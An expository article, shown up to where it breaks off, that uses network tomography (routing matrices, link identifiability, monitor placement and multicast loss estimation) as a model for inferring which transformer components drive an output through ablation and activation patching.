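# Network tomography as a model for recovering computation paths in neural networks

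## What network tomography measures, and what a computation path in a model is

Network tomography is a set of statistical methods for inferring properties of a computer network's hidden links, such as each link's data loss and delay, from measurements at the network's edges. Statisticians and network engineers have worked on it since the 1990s. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it, have since faced a similar problem. They want to know the properties of many internal parts and often have to infer them from the network's outputs. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) explicitly compares the two problems and describes common experiments on language models with the same linear equation that network engineers use.

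### Packets, links and probes

A computer network consists of nodes, which are computers and routers, and links, which are the direct connections between them. To send a file, a computer cuts it into packets and adds to each one its origin, its destination and instructions for reassembling the file. Routers pass each packet along a path, the sequence of links between sender and receiver. *Network Tomography* (Lawrence, Michailidis and colleagues, 2005) compares the routers to intersections in a road network. Packets queue in a block of memory at each router until their turn to move on to the next. If the memory is full when a packet arrives, the router discards the packet, and under some protocols the sender is not notified. Queues cause most of the packet loss on a network and much of the delay, but maintenance and power failures also cause losses.

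A link's pass rate is the probability that a packet gets across it. Its delay is the time the signal spends travelling plus the time the packet waits in queues, and a path's delay is the sum of its links' delays. Loss and delay are both random, especially when a lot of other traffic competes for the same routers. The analyst partly chooses what counts as one link. For example, *Network Tomography*, a survey of the field by Castro, Coates and colleagues (2004), lets a single link stand for a chain of physical connections with routers in between.

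A monitor is a node that can send, receive and time packets, and a probe is a packet that a monitor sends to take a measurement. Lawrence and colleagues illustrate this with the campus network of the University of North Carolina. One monitor in the computer science building sends probes to 14 receivers around the campus, including a library, the dentistry school and several dormitories. The equipment records only whether each probe arrived and how long it took from end to end, not what happened on each link. If a probe takes 40 milliseconds over two links, the delays could be 10 and 30, or 35 and 5, and the total is not enough to tell which.

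### Why engineers cannot simply read the routers

Routers can count the packets they handle and drop, and collecting those counts is fairly straightforward on a network with a single owner. The internet has many owners, and Castro and colleagues give several reasons why this approach fails there. Owners have no real incentive to gather loss and delay figures for other people, and they generally treat the figures they have as confidential. Gathering the figures takes hardware and computation, and sending them uses bandwidth. Many service providers also depend on parts of the network that belong to another company. Tomography needs much less, because internal nodes only have to forward packets, which they do anyway, as *Network Tomography Based on Additive Metrics* (2008) points out.

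The widely used tool traceroute lists the routers on a path, which might seem to make network tomography unnecessary. Every packet carries a time-to-live number, which each router lowers by one. The router that brings it to zero discards the packet and normally sends back an error message. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes how traceroute sends packets with increasing time-to-live values to collect a reply from each router in turn.

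The list often has gaps. Some routers never reply or limit how often they do, and others reply from a different address than the one the probe reached, as *Martians Among Us* (2025) notes. Operators also send traffic through tunnels, which according to *Overconfident Coordinates* (2026) can hide the routers inside them or make two routers look like neighbours when no physical link joins them. In *The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* (2025), traceroutes between sites inside Google Cloud showed no intermediate routers, and on routes between Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS the researchers uncovered less than 1% of the tunnels.

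Traceroute's timings are also hard to interpret because they cover a round trip, and the reply often returns by a different route. A packet may travel from A to B through X and Y while the reply returns through Y, Z and X, so subtracting one router's time from the next router's does not reliably give the delay of the link between them. Slow processing inside the network also inflates the times. Partly for this reason, *Locating and Enumerating Anycast* (2026), a study of internet addresses that several servers share, accepts a router as a reference point only if it lies within 9 milliseconds of the measuring computer. Timing packets in one direction would avoid the return trip but would require synchronised clocks at both ends, which Castro and colleagues call extremely difficult to arrange.

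### Two problems with one name

The statistician Yehuda Vardi coined the term "network tomography" in 1996. Castro and colleagues attribute the name to the similarity with medical tomography, in which a scanner sends rays through a body from many angles and a computer reconstructs the tissue inside from the rays that pass through.

Vardi wanted to estimate the amount of traffic between each pair of endpoints, rather than loss or delay, but he had only the total traffic on each link. Suppose that traffic from Lyon to Paris and traffic from Dijon to Paris share a final link. A counter on that link gives the total but not how much came from each city. The packets carry their origins and destinations, but Lawrence and colleagues explain that there are far too many to inspect one by one. They call inferring these amounts from link totals "passive tomography" because it relies on existing traffic.

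In active tomography, an engineer sends probes from the edge of the network, observes what happens to them over whole paths, and infers the pass rate or delay of each link. *Statistical inverse problems in active network tomography* (2007) calls this the "opposite" of Vardi's problem. Researchers have also tried to recover the network's layout from traffic measurements, and *Traffic Rate Network Tomography with Higher-Order Cumulants* (2020) lists this work alongside the other two kinds.

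Active tomography is the version that resembles the study of a neural network, because in both cases the investigator chooses the inputs and wants to learn about the parts between input and output. Castro and colleagues insist that probing must not significantly distort the state of the communication network. For example, flooding a link with probes fills the queues whose delay the probes were meant to measure.

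### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. For every token position it then keeps a running total called the residual stream. Each layer of the model has a set of attention heads, which work side by side, followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP block. The heads move information from one token's position to another's, and the MLP block transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, think of the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. After L layers, and leaving out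 some rescaling steps, the stream holds

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

where h₀ is the starting vector, aₖ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer k, and mₖ is the output of that layer's MLP block. An activation is any such intermediate value on a particular input.

The formula is less like the sum of link delays along a path than it looks, because its terms depend on one another. Castro and colleagues treat the links of a network as independent, which they admit is not strictly true but defend as a good first approximation. A transformer computes each term from a stream that already includes the earlier terms, so changing an early head can alter all the later terms.

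At the end the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next; the higher the logit, the more probable the token. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes a sentence that opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Its main measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Someone studying the model from its outputs can use the logit difference as a network engineer uses a probe's arrival time.

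### Circuits, ablation and patching

A component is any part of a model that researchers can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a direction in the activations. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers think produce a given behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose for the name task contains 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to keep attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output. A computation path is a chain of components along which information from the input reaches the output. One example is the route from the second "John" through these groups of heads to the logits.

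To test whether a component belongs in a circuit, researchers change it and measure the effect on the model's output. Ablation replaces the component's output with zero or with its average. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that contained three unrelated names, and recorded how the logit difference changed. They preferred the average to zero because zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the model may rely on the usual level of a head's output. The average keeps the information that a name is coming but not which name it is.

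Patching replaces a component's output with its output on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the output of an MLP block, inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Ablating the same block could harm the answer for several reasons, since its activations may also reflect that the sentence is in English or that it states a fact about a location. Patching isolates the effect of changing the landmark, but the result applies only to the contrast between those two prompts. It will not reveal a component that does the same thing for both, even if that component is necessary for the answer.

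Path patching is a narrower variant that sends the changed output to only one chosen later component and gives all the others the original. Researchers can use it to find out whether one head influences another directly or through a third. Of the methods mentioned here, it comes closest to testing a single connection.

### Why measure a model whose weights are open?

Network tomography might help determine which hidden components carried a given output, and whether measurements can identify them uniquely. The two settings correspond roughly as follows.

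| Computer network | Model |
| --- | --- |
| Link with an unknown pass rate or delay | Component with an unknown effect on the output |
| Path from sender to receiver | Chain of components from input token to logits |
| Probe | One run under a chosen input or intervention |
| Loss or delay at the receiver | Change in a logit difference |

One objection is that tomography is unnecessary for neural networks. Network engineers use it because they have no access to the routers, but anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can inspect all of them and record every activation.

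Causal effects cannot be looked up. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but not the mechanisms it produces, so there is no blueprint to consult. The weights determine every output, but they contain no entry for how much a particular head contributed to "Mary", or even for which weights mattered. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which a weight can have no effect on a given input. It may feed a neuron of a common type that outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and the neuron's input may be negative in that case. Or it may respond only to directions in which the activations are zero. A researcher has to run the model to find out whether either applies, and run it again with a component changed to learn how much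 that component matters. Erramilli starts from the same point, that a component's effect has to be measured because it cannot be read off the model.

It is also unclear what a model's components should be. A network engineer may draw the map coarsely or finely, but the routers and cables exist either way. Bushnaq and colleagues observe that a model's weights amount to one long vector with no obvious division into parts. Heads and neurons are convenient units, but Sharkey and colleagues report that both often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

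Unlike a network engineer, the researcher can change any component and repeat a run under the same conditions. But each intervention puts the model into a state it would not otherwise have been in, so it is much more disruptive than the probes Castro and colleagues had in mind. Erramilli stresses that the choice of intervention affects the size of the measurement error as well as what the researcher learns.

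Access to a model's internals does not guarantee a unique answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, warn that it can be hard to validate that the circuits researchers find are unique. Part of the difficulty is that models with quite different internals can perform well. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose outputs, when patched in from another prompt, made the model prefer that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. In one run a single head was enough, and in another the smallest set they found had five. The two models' accuracies on the task were 99% and 97%.

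## Writing the equations and checking whether they have one answer

An engineer can often tell before sending any probes whether a set of measurements will have only one explanation. If each measurement is a sum of unknown link values, the answer depends only on which links each path uses. The same algebra applies when a researcher changes several components of a neural network at once and treats the result as the sum of their effects, but it is easier to follow on a computer network with a few links.

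### From paths to equations

Suppose one link joins a sender, A, to a router, and two more links join the router to receivers B and C. Every probe from A crosses the first link and then takes the branch to B or the branch to C. Let x₁ be the delay of the shared link, x₂ the delay of B's branch and x₃ the delay of C's branch. If probes take 50 milliseconds to reach B and 70 to reach C, then x₁ + x₂ = 50 and x₁ + x₃ = 70. In matrix form this is

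$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\\x_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}50\\70\end{pmatrix}$$

or R w = c for short. R is the routing matrix, with one row per path and one column per link. An entry is 1 if the path uses the link and 0 if it does not. The column w holds the unknown link values, and c holds the path totals.

Delays vary from packet to packet, so w usually stands for average delays, which add up along a path just as single delays do. Measurements also contain errors, so *PLATONT* (2025), which proposes one learning-based method for several kinds of tomography, adds an error term to the equation. Errors are a separate problem from uniqueness. A link value is identifiable if perfect measurements of the same paths would determine it, so averaging repeated measurements cannot make an unidentifiable value identifiable.

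Pass rates multiply instead of adding. If a packet has a 0.98 chance of crossing one link and a 0.95 chance of crossing the next, and the losses are independent, it has a 0.931 chance of crossing both. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log(\text{pass rate of path}) = \sum_{\text{links on path}} \log(\text{pass rate of link})$$

The same routing matrix therefore works for loss, with logarithms in w and c. *An Algebraic Approach to Practical and Scalable Overlay Network Monitoring* (Chen, Bindel and colleagues, 2004) uses this form. It would fail if links tended to drop packets at the same moments, but the paper cites earlier work arguing that large, lasting dependence between links is unlikely on the internet because its links and traffic are so varied. In the paper's internet experiments, dependence between links had little effect on accuracy. *Quantum-Classical Coexistence Network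 Tomography* (2026) applies the same matrix and logarithms to optical fibres that carry quantum and conventional signals together.

### Rank and null space

Delays of (30, 20, 40) and (10, 40, 60) both fit the two measurements from A. In the second solution, the shared link's delay is 20 milliseconds shorter and each branch's is 20 milliseconds longer. Every path crosses the shared link once and one branch once, so the totals stay the same. Zhao, Chen and Bindel use the same fork in *Scalable Deterministic Overlay Network Diagnosis* and give the direction of this change as (−1, 1, 1).

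The null space of R is the set of all changes to w that leave every path total unchanged. Here it consists of the multiples of (−1, 1, 1). The rank of R is the largest number of its rows you can pick so that none is a combination of the others. The rank and the dimension of the null space always add up to the number of links, here 2 + 1 = 3. All the link values are identifiable if and only if the rank equals the number of links, which means the null space contains only zero.

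A million more probes along the same two paths would give more precise values for 50 and 70 but would not separate the two solutions. Since delays cannot be negative, x₁ must lie between 0 and 50, and the difference x₃ − x₂ is 20 in every solution. A weighted sum of link values is identifiable exactly when its weights are a linear combination of the rows of R, which means they lie in the row space of R. Equivalently, the sum must stay the same when the link values move along the null space. A step of (−1, 1, 1) does not change x₃ − x₂ but lowers x₁ by 1.

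Now suppose B can also send, and a probe from B to C takes 60 milliseconds. This adds the equation x₂ + x₃ = 60, and the rank rises to 3. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2x₁ = 60, so the delays must be (30, 20, 40). The other solution would have needed 100 milliseconds between B and C. But the new probe crosses B's branch towards the router, while the earlier one crossed it in the opposite direction, so this only works if the link has the same delay both ways. (If only A can send, an engineer can instead compare probes that cross the shared link together, which requires a statistical method.)

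Having as many paths as links does not guarantee a single answer. Chen and colleagues give an example with three computers, three links and three paths. One path uses links 1 and 2, another uses link 3, and the last uses all three. The last path's row is the sum of the other two rows, so the rank is only 2. Links 1 and 2 always appear together, so the measurements give only their sum.

Some redundancies are harder to spot. In *NetBouncer*, a paper on a system for finding faults in Microsoft's data centres, Tan, Jin and colleagues describe a switch with links to two servers below it and two switches above it. Four paths each use one lower link and one upper link, and no two links always appear together on the same paths. However, the product of the pass rates of the left-to-left and right-to-right paths equals the product for the two paths that cross over, so one equation is redundant. Raising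 the logarithms of both lower links' pass rates by some amount and reducing those of both upper links by the same amount would leave every path's pass rate unchanged.

### Why two monitors never identify every link

Checking the rank directly means listing the possible paths, and a large network has a huge number of them. It would be more useful to tell from the map whether enough independent paths exist. *Identifiability of Link Metrics Based on End-to-end Path Measurements* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2013) gives the exact conditions under which they do, but it makes fairly strong assumptions. It assumes that the engineer has a correct map and that link values are constant, add up along a path, and are the same in both directions. It also assumes that monitors can choose the route of every probe, though a route has to run between two different monitors and cannot visit any node twice.

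Even with this much control, two monitors cannot identify every link of any network with at least two links, wherever the engineer puts them. To see why, call the links that touch a monitor exterior and the rest interior, and suppose the engineer somehow already has the exact value of every interior link. Each path leaves the first monitor by one exterior link and reaches the second by another. After subtracting the known middle part, every measurement reduces to

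$$a_i + b_j = \text{a known number}$$

where aᵢ is a link at the first monitor and bⱼ is a link at the second. Adding 1 millisecond to every aᵢ and subtracting 1 from every bⱼ changes none of these sums. With three exterior links at each monitor there are up to nine equations for six unknowns, but the rank is at most five. For k₁ links at one monitor and k₂ at the other, it is at most k₁ + k₂ − 1, which is always one too few. The redundant equation in the data centre example has the same cause.

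The only identifiable exterior link is a direct link between the monitors, which a single probe can measure separately. None of the others is identifiable, because the value of any one of them would determine the rest. Letting probes loop through the interior would not help, because the loops add no information about the exterior links.

### Which interior links two monitors can identify

The interior is a different matter. Suppose there are two separate routes between the monitors, one through node u and one through node v, and a link joins u to v. The engineer wants that link's delay, y, and measures four paths:

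| Path | Total delay (ms) |
| --- | --- |
| First monitor, u, second monitor | 30 |
| First monitor, v, second monitor | 20 |
| First monitor, u, v, second monitor | 22 |
| First monitor, v, u, second monitor | 42 |

The first two paths together cross each of the four exterior links once, and the last two do the same but also cross the middle link twice. So y = (22 + 42 − 30 − 20) / 2 = 7 milliseconds, although the four exterior delays remain unknown. If each path total has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds, the estimate of y also has a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds, which is large relative to a 7-millisecond delay.

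Ma and colleagues call a link that can be measured this way a cross-link. Their other type of link, a shortcut, joins the two ends of a stretch whose total is already known. To measure it, the engineer compares two paths that differ only in that one takes the shortcut and the other takes the known stretch.

If the interior is connected and no direct link joins the monitors, two monitors identify every interior link if and only if:

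1. after the removal of any one interior link, the network would still stay connected if it lost any other single link;
2. with a direct link added between the monitors, the network would stay connected if it lost any two nodes.

To see why the first condition is necessary, suppose that removing two interior links together would split the network in two. If both monitors are on the same side, a path that leaves by one of these links has to come back by the other, so only the sum of their delays is identifiable. If the monitors are on opposite sides, every path crosses exactly one of the two links. The engineer could then add 1 millisecond to both links and subtract 1 from every link at the first monitor without changing any path's total.

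When the second condition fails, some region of the network connects to the rest through at most two nodes. Every probe that crosses the region enters at one of these nodes and leaves at the other. They therefore act as the region's only two monitors, so the negative result for two monitors applies inside it.

*Identification of Additive Link Metrics* (2020) gives the full argument that the conditions are sufficient. When both conditions hold, every interior link is either a cross-link or a shortcut, and each shortcut lies on an interior loop whose other links are all cross-links. The engineer can therefore measure the cross-links first and use them as the known stretch.

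### Adding monitors and choosing where they go

With three or more monitors, every link can be identified in some networks. To find which ones, Ma and colleagues add two imaginary monitors to the map and join each to all the real monitors. Every real link is then in the interior of the enlarged network, so the earlier result covers it. The two conditions in that result also reduce to the single requirement that the enlarged network stay connected after the loss of any two nodes.

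The imaginary monitors add no information, because any path between them that uses real links contains a path between two real monitors, which the engineer could already have measured. In the fork, if A, B and C are all monitors, each connects to the router and to both imaginary monitors. Removing any two of these six nodes leaves the other four connected, which agrees with the unique solution of (30, 20, 40).

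Ma and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds the smallest sufficient set of monitors. It rests on a few rules about where a monitor is unavoidable:

- A node with only one link must be a monitor, because no probe could otherwise cross that link without turning back.
- A node with exactly two links must be a monitor, because otherwise the two always appear together.
- A region that connects to the rest of the network through two nodes needs at least one monitor besides those two.
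- A region that connects through a single node needs at least two monitors besides that node.

The algorithm splits the network into such regions, adds monitors where the rules require them, and adds more if the total is below three. The group proved that the resulting set is always sufficient, and no smaller set could work because each rule is necessary. The running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and links. On the paper's example network of 22 nodes, the algorithm selects 11 as monitors.

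### How many monitors real networks need

Ma and colleagues ran the algorithm on maps of nine internet providers from Rocketfuel, a mapping project of the early 2000s. The share of nodes that had to be monitors ranged from 15% to 64%. On five networks from a 2013 dataset, it ranged from 11% to 84%. These numbers are high mainly because providers have many gateway routers that lead to customers or other providers, and the maps show these gateways as nodes with a single link.

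Monitor placement matters a great deal. When Ma and colleagues chose 99% of a provider's nodes at random as monitors in the older maps, the chance of identifying every link was at most 50%, because missing a single gateway is enough to prevent it.

A full set of monitors may cost too much, so Ma, He and colleagues asked in *Link Identifiability in Communication Networks with Two Monitors* how many links one well-placed pair could identify. The table compares the two approaches for six of the nine providers.

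| Provider | Nodes | Links | Monitors needed for all links | Links identifiable with two monitors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abovenet | 182 | 294 | 117 | 43% |
| Ebone | 172 | 381 | 55 | 75% |
| Tiscali | 240 | 404 | 138 | 49% |
| AT&T | 631 | 2,078 | 208 | 82% |
| Verio | 960 | 2,821 | 408 | 78% |
| Level3 | 624 | 5,298 | 94 | 97% |

For the largest networks, including the last three in the table, the researchers tried only 2,000 random pairs of monitors, so the best pair may identify even more links. Verio needs 408 monitors for complete coverage, but two can identify more than three quarters of its links. Most of these networks have a dense core with many ways around any node, and a pair of monitors can identify nearly every link inside it. The links that the pair can't identify are mostly at the sparse edges.

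In simulated networks, the number of monitors needed depended heavily on these edges. Ma and colleagues generated networks of 150 nodes by attaching each new node to existing ones, favoring those that already had many links. The networks needed 3 monitors on average when each new node was added with three links, and about 74 when it was added with two.

An engineer with a budget for more than two monitors can add them one at a time, each where it makes the most additional links identifiable. Greedy methods like this often miss the best overall choice, but according to the thesis *Identifiability of link metrics in communication networks*, this one is provably optimal if no single node's loss would split the network. On the provider maps that do not meet that condition, it came close to the maximum number of identifiable links.

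### One-way links and fixed routes

The assumption that links behave the same in both directions is weak. Xia and Tse (2006) point out in *Inference of Link Delay in Communication Networks* that a link's delay depends on its traffic, which is rarely equal both ways. They treat each direction as a separate link and find that a link is identifiable only if it directly joins two monitors. Under this much stricter condition, every node would have to be a monitor to cover the whole network.

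Any probe that enters an ordinary router also leaves it, so adding 5 milliseconds to every link into the router and subtracting 5 from every link out of it changes no path total, however many paths there are. In the fork, treating each direction separately gives six links and six paths between A, B and C, but the rank is only 5 and none of the six links is identifiable. The solution of (30, 20, 40) therefore depends on an assumption about the links that the measurements cannot confirm.

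If probes may double back, an engineer can still measure a link's round-trip delay by sending one probe along a route, sending another that also goes back and forth once over the link, and subtracting the first probe's delay from the second's. Xia and Tse consider this good enough for purposes such as finding faults, even though it does not show which direction is slow. Tan and colleagues make a similar compromise in *NetBouncer*. Their probes travel up to a switch and back down the same route, so each link has one pass rate for the round trip. They accept losing the direction because a link that drops packets in either direction needs fixing.

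Control over routes is the other demanding assumption. It is realistic inside a network with one owner, and *NetBouncer* achieves it by wrapping each probe in an outer packet addressed to the switch it should pass through. On the open internet, routers determine the path, so the engineer has to accept the rows that existing routes provide, and these may have a much lower rank than the map would allow. Finding the smallest sufficient set of monitors also becomes NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Ma and colleagues note that it remains NP-hard even if some nodes can control their local routing.

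### What an engineer can still learn

Even when the measurements don't determine the values of single links, they may determine the combined value of a short stretch of a path. Zhao, Chen and Bindel (2009), in *Towards Unbiased End-to-End Network Diagnosis*, look for the shortest runs of consecutive links whose combined value lies in the row space. If links have the same loss rate in both directions, a run can be as short as one link. They prove that if links are one-way, no run shorter than a complete path is identifiable, apart from loops.

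They get around this with a fact about loss that needs no statistical assumption. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so if a path loses no packets, none of its links does either. More than half of the internet paths in their experiments lost nothing. They set the links on those paths to zero loss, removed them from the equations, and solved for the rest. In a test with 135 computers and 18,090 paths, this narrowed the source of loss on a bad path to about four consecutive links on average. They also counted paths with very slight loss as lossless, which introduces a small error. Without that approximation, the method does not work for delay, because no link has zero delay.

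*NetBouncer* relies on the same fact. Tan and colleagues prove that, in the layered networks typical of data centres, probing every path from the servers to the top switches identifies all the links if and only if at least one loss-free path passes through each switch. The system reports any switch without such a path as faulty. By the time of the paper, Microsoft had used it for three years, with no false alarms and only a few missed faults. Where loss-free paths are too rare for this method, an engineer can assume that only a few links are bad and look for the smallest set that explains the data, but that assumption can be wrong.

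An engineer who only wants to steer traffic away from bad paths needs path totals, not link values. For this purpose, Chen and colleagues measured a largest possible set of independent paths and calculated the other paths' totals as combinations of those measurements. In their tests, the number of paths to measure grew roughly as n log n for n computers, while the number of possible paths grows as n². In an internet experiment with 2,550 paths, the average error in the estimated loss rate was 0.0027, even though about a tenth of the paths had incomplete or missing route information.

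These predictions are reliable only for paths whose rows are linear combinations of the measured paths' rows. In the fork, (30, 20, 40) and (10, 40, 60) give the same delays for the two paths from A, but the first predicts a delay of 60 milliseconds between B and C and the second 100.

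## Estimating link loss and delay from probes that share a path

In the fork, two very different sets of average delays fit the measurements from A. Loss is ambiguous in the same way if the engineer only counts how many packets each receiver gets, because those totals don't show which probes each one missed. If B and C tend to miss the same probes, the shared link is probably dropping them. If they miss different ones, the losses are on the branches.

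This comparison needs probes that cross the shared link together. With multicast, the sender emits one packet addressed to several receivers, and routers copy it only where the paths separate. A single packet crosses the shared link, so a loss there affects every receiver beyond it. *Multicast-based inference of network-internal loss characteristics* (Cáceres, Duffield and colleagues, 1999) used multicast probes to estimate the pass rate of every link in a tree.

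### Three pass rates from two receivers

Suppose A sends 1,000 multicast probes with these results:

| Received by | Probes |
| --- | --- |
| Both B and C | 684 |
| B only | 171 |
| C only | 76 |
| Neither | 69 |

Let α₁ be the pass rate of the shared link, α₂ that of B's branch and α₃ that of C's branch. B received 855 probes and C received 760, so α₁α₂ = 0.855 and α₁α₃ = 0.76. Those two equations allow any value of α₁ from 0.855 to 1.

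The number of probes that reached both receivers settles the matter. If the links drop packets independently, a probe reaches both with probability α₁α₂α₃. A perfect shared link would put all the losses on the branches, and about 650 probes would reach both receivers. At the other extreme, with α₁ = 0.855 and a perfect branch to B, 760 would. The actual count of 684 corresponds to just one value in between:

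$$\alpha_1=\frac{P(B)\,P(C)}{P(B\text{ and }C)}=\frac{0.855\times 0.76}{0.684}=0.95$$

The branches follow from

$$\alpha_2=\frac{P(B\text{ and }C)}{P(C)}=\frac{0.684}{0.76}=0.90,\qquad \alpha_3=\frac{P(B\text{ and }C)}{P(B)}=\frac{0.684}{0.855}=0.80$$

The formula for α₂ uses the 760 probes that arrived at C, because each of them must have crossed the shared link and reached the router. B received 684 of them, or 90%. Of the 69 probes that reached neither B nor C, about 50 failed on the shared link, and the other 19 crossed it but failed on both branches.

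If A had sent separate probes to B and C, there would be no such list, and the data would give only the two products. *Statistical inverse problems in active network tomography* uses this contrast to show how much the results depend on the way the engineer sends the probes.

### Larger trees

On a larger tree, the same argument applies at each router. Let Aₖ be the probability that a probe reaches router k, and let γₖ be the probability that at least one receiver below k gets it. The receivers' logs give γₖ directly. Once a probe has reached k, what happens below one of its onward links is independent of what happens below the others, so

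$$1-\frac{\gamma_k}{A_k}=\prod_{j}\left(1-\frac{\gamma_j}{A_k}\right)$$

where j runs over the nodes directly below k. Both sides are the probability that a probe which reached k gets to no receiver. Aₖ is the only unknown. With two onward links, the solution is the formula for the fork. Three links give a quadratic equation and four a cubic, but exactly one root is larger than γₖ, as Aₖ has to be. At a receiver, Aₖ is just the share of probes received. The pass rate of the link into k is then Aₖ divided by the same quantity for the node above.

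For example, suppose receiver C is replaced by a router with two receivers, D and E, below it. Of 10,000 probes, 6,840 reach D, 3,800 reach E and 3,420 reach both, so the probability of reaching the new router is 0.684 × 0.38 / 0.342 = 0.76. The next step treats D and E as a single receiver, even though neither receives every probe that reaches their router. Of the same 10,000 probes, 7,220 reach at least one of D and E, 8,550 reach B, and 6,498 reach both B and at least one of D and E. The probability of reaching the upper router is therefore 0.855 × 0.722 / 0.6498 = 0.95, and the link between the routers has a pass rate of 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.80.

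This procedure identifies every link's pass rate if each router on the tree has at least two onward links and no link drops every packet. If a router has only one onward link, every probe path that includes the link before it also includes the link after it, so the data give only the product of their pass rates. If a link drops every packet, the pass rates of the links beyond it can't be measured.

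Engineers often don't want to send every probe to every receiver. With 11 receivers, each probe has 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible outcomes, and the probes load the whole network equally, including parts the engineer may want to disturb as little as possible. *Statistical inverse problems* therefore considers schemes that send probes to a few receivers at a time and combine the results. Such a scheme identifies all the pass rates if and only if it covers every receiver and, for every internal router, includes at least one group of receivers whose paths separate at that router.

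In the article's example with 11 receivers and four internal routers, five pairs and one single receiver are enough to meet the conditions. A scheme with two groups of four, one pair and one single receiver does not meet them, despite its larger groups, because at one router, no group's paths separate. The data would be the same if the pass rate of the link into that router were raised by some factor and the pass rates of all the links out of it were lowered by the same factor.

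When groups overlap only partly, there is no simple formula for the estimates. *Statistical inverse problems* uses a method that starts from guessed pass rates, divides the missing probes among the links where they may have failed, recalculates the pass rates and repeats. The method works reasonably well on small and medium networks but takes too much computation on large ones. Using pairs makes each step simple but gives less precise estimates than larger groups would.

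### How precise the estimates are

For the fork with n probes, the variance of the estimated pass rate of the shared link is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\alpha_1(1-\alpha_1)+\alpha_1\frac{(1-\alpha_2)(1-\alpha_3)}{\alpha_2\alpha_3}\right]$$

The first term is the variance the estimate would have if the router counted the packets. The second is the variance added by measuring from the edge. In the example, the estimated loss on the shared link is 5%, with a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, compared with 0.69 for a direct count.

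The second term contains the product of the branches' loss rates, so it almost vanishes when loss is low. If every link loses 1% of its packets, the term adds only about 1% to the variance. Cáceres and colleagues found that for any tree with small losses, the variance of a link's estimate is roughly the link's loss rate divided by n.

Small loss rates take many probes to measure, even with direct access to the router. Estimating a loss rate of 1% with a standard error of a tenth of the rate takes about 10,000 probes, and estimating a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision takes about 100,000.

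Sometimes the formula gives a pass rate above 1. If B still receives 855 probes and C 760, but only 640 reach both, the estimate for the shared link is 1.015. This happens whenever fewer probes reach both receivers than would if their losses were unrelated. The excess here is about two standard errors, and chance can easily produce one that small if the shared link loses almost no probes. The best estimate within the permitted range is then 1. A larger excess suggests that something is wrong with the logs, the map or the assumption of independence.

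With two receivers this is the only check available, because the data contain three independent frequencies and there are three unknowns. With a third receiver on the same router, there are seven frequencies and four unknowns. Each pair of receivers then gives its own estimate of the shared link, and these estimates should agree to within sampling error.

### If the links are not independent

Suppose the true pass rates are still 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, but losses on the two branches have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because the same bursts of traffic hit both. A probe that reaches the router now crosses both branches with probability 0.75 instead of 0.72. The formulas give these estimates:

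| Link | True loss | Estimated loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared link | 5% | 8.8% |
| Branch to B | 10% | 6.3% |
| Branch to C | 20% | 16.7% |

The method attributes all joint loss beyond what chance would produce to the shared link, so it overestimates loss there and underestimates it on the branches. All three estimates look plausible and fit the data perfectly, so more probes would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong answer. A third branch with independent losses would reveal the error, because pairs that include that branch would give the correct value of 0.95 for the shared link, while the pair B and C would give 0.91.

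Dependence over time harms the estimates less. Packet losses often come in bursts, so 1,000 closely spaced probes carry less information than 1,000 independent ones, but the estimates still approach the right values as long as bursts on different links are unrelated and conditions stay stable. *Statistical inverse problems* describes stable conditions as a reasonable assumption because probing takes only minutes. It expresses less confidence in independence between links, and adds that general results are hard to obtain because the form of dependence varies between networks.

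In a neural network, the corresponding assumption would be much harder to defend, because later components depend on earlier ones. A correlation between two of the model's outputs could come from a shared component or from one component feeding another. The model also has no random traffic, so any variation has to come from the choice of inputs or interventions.

### Delay variances without delay averages

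Multicast probes also separate the variability of link delays. Let X₁ be a probe's delay on the shared link and X₂ and X₃ the delays on the branches. The path delays are X₁ + X₂ and X₁ + X₃. If the three are independent, X₁ is the only reason for the path delays to vary together, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_1+X_2,\;X_1+X_3)=\operatorname{Var}(X_1)$$

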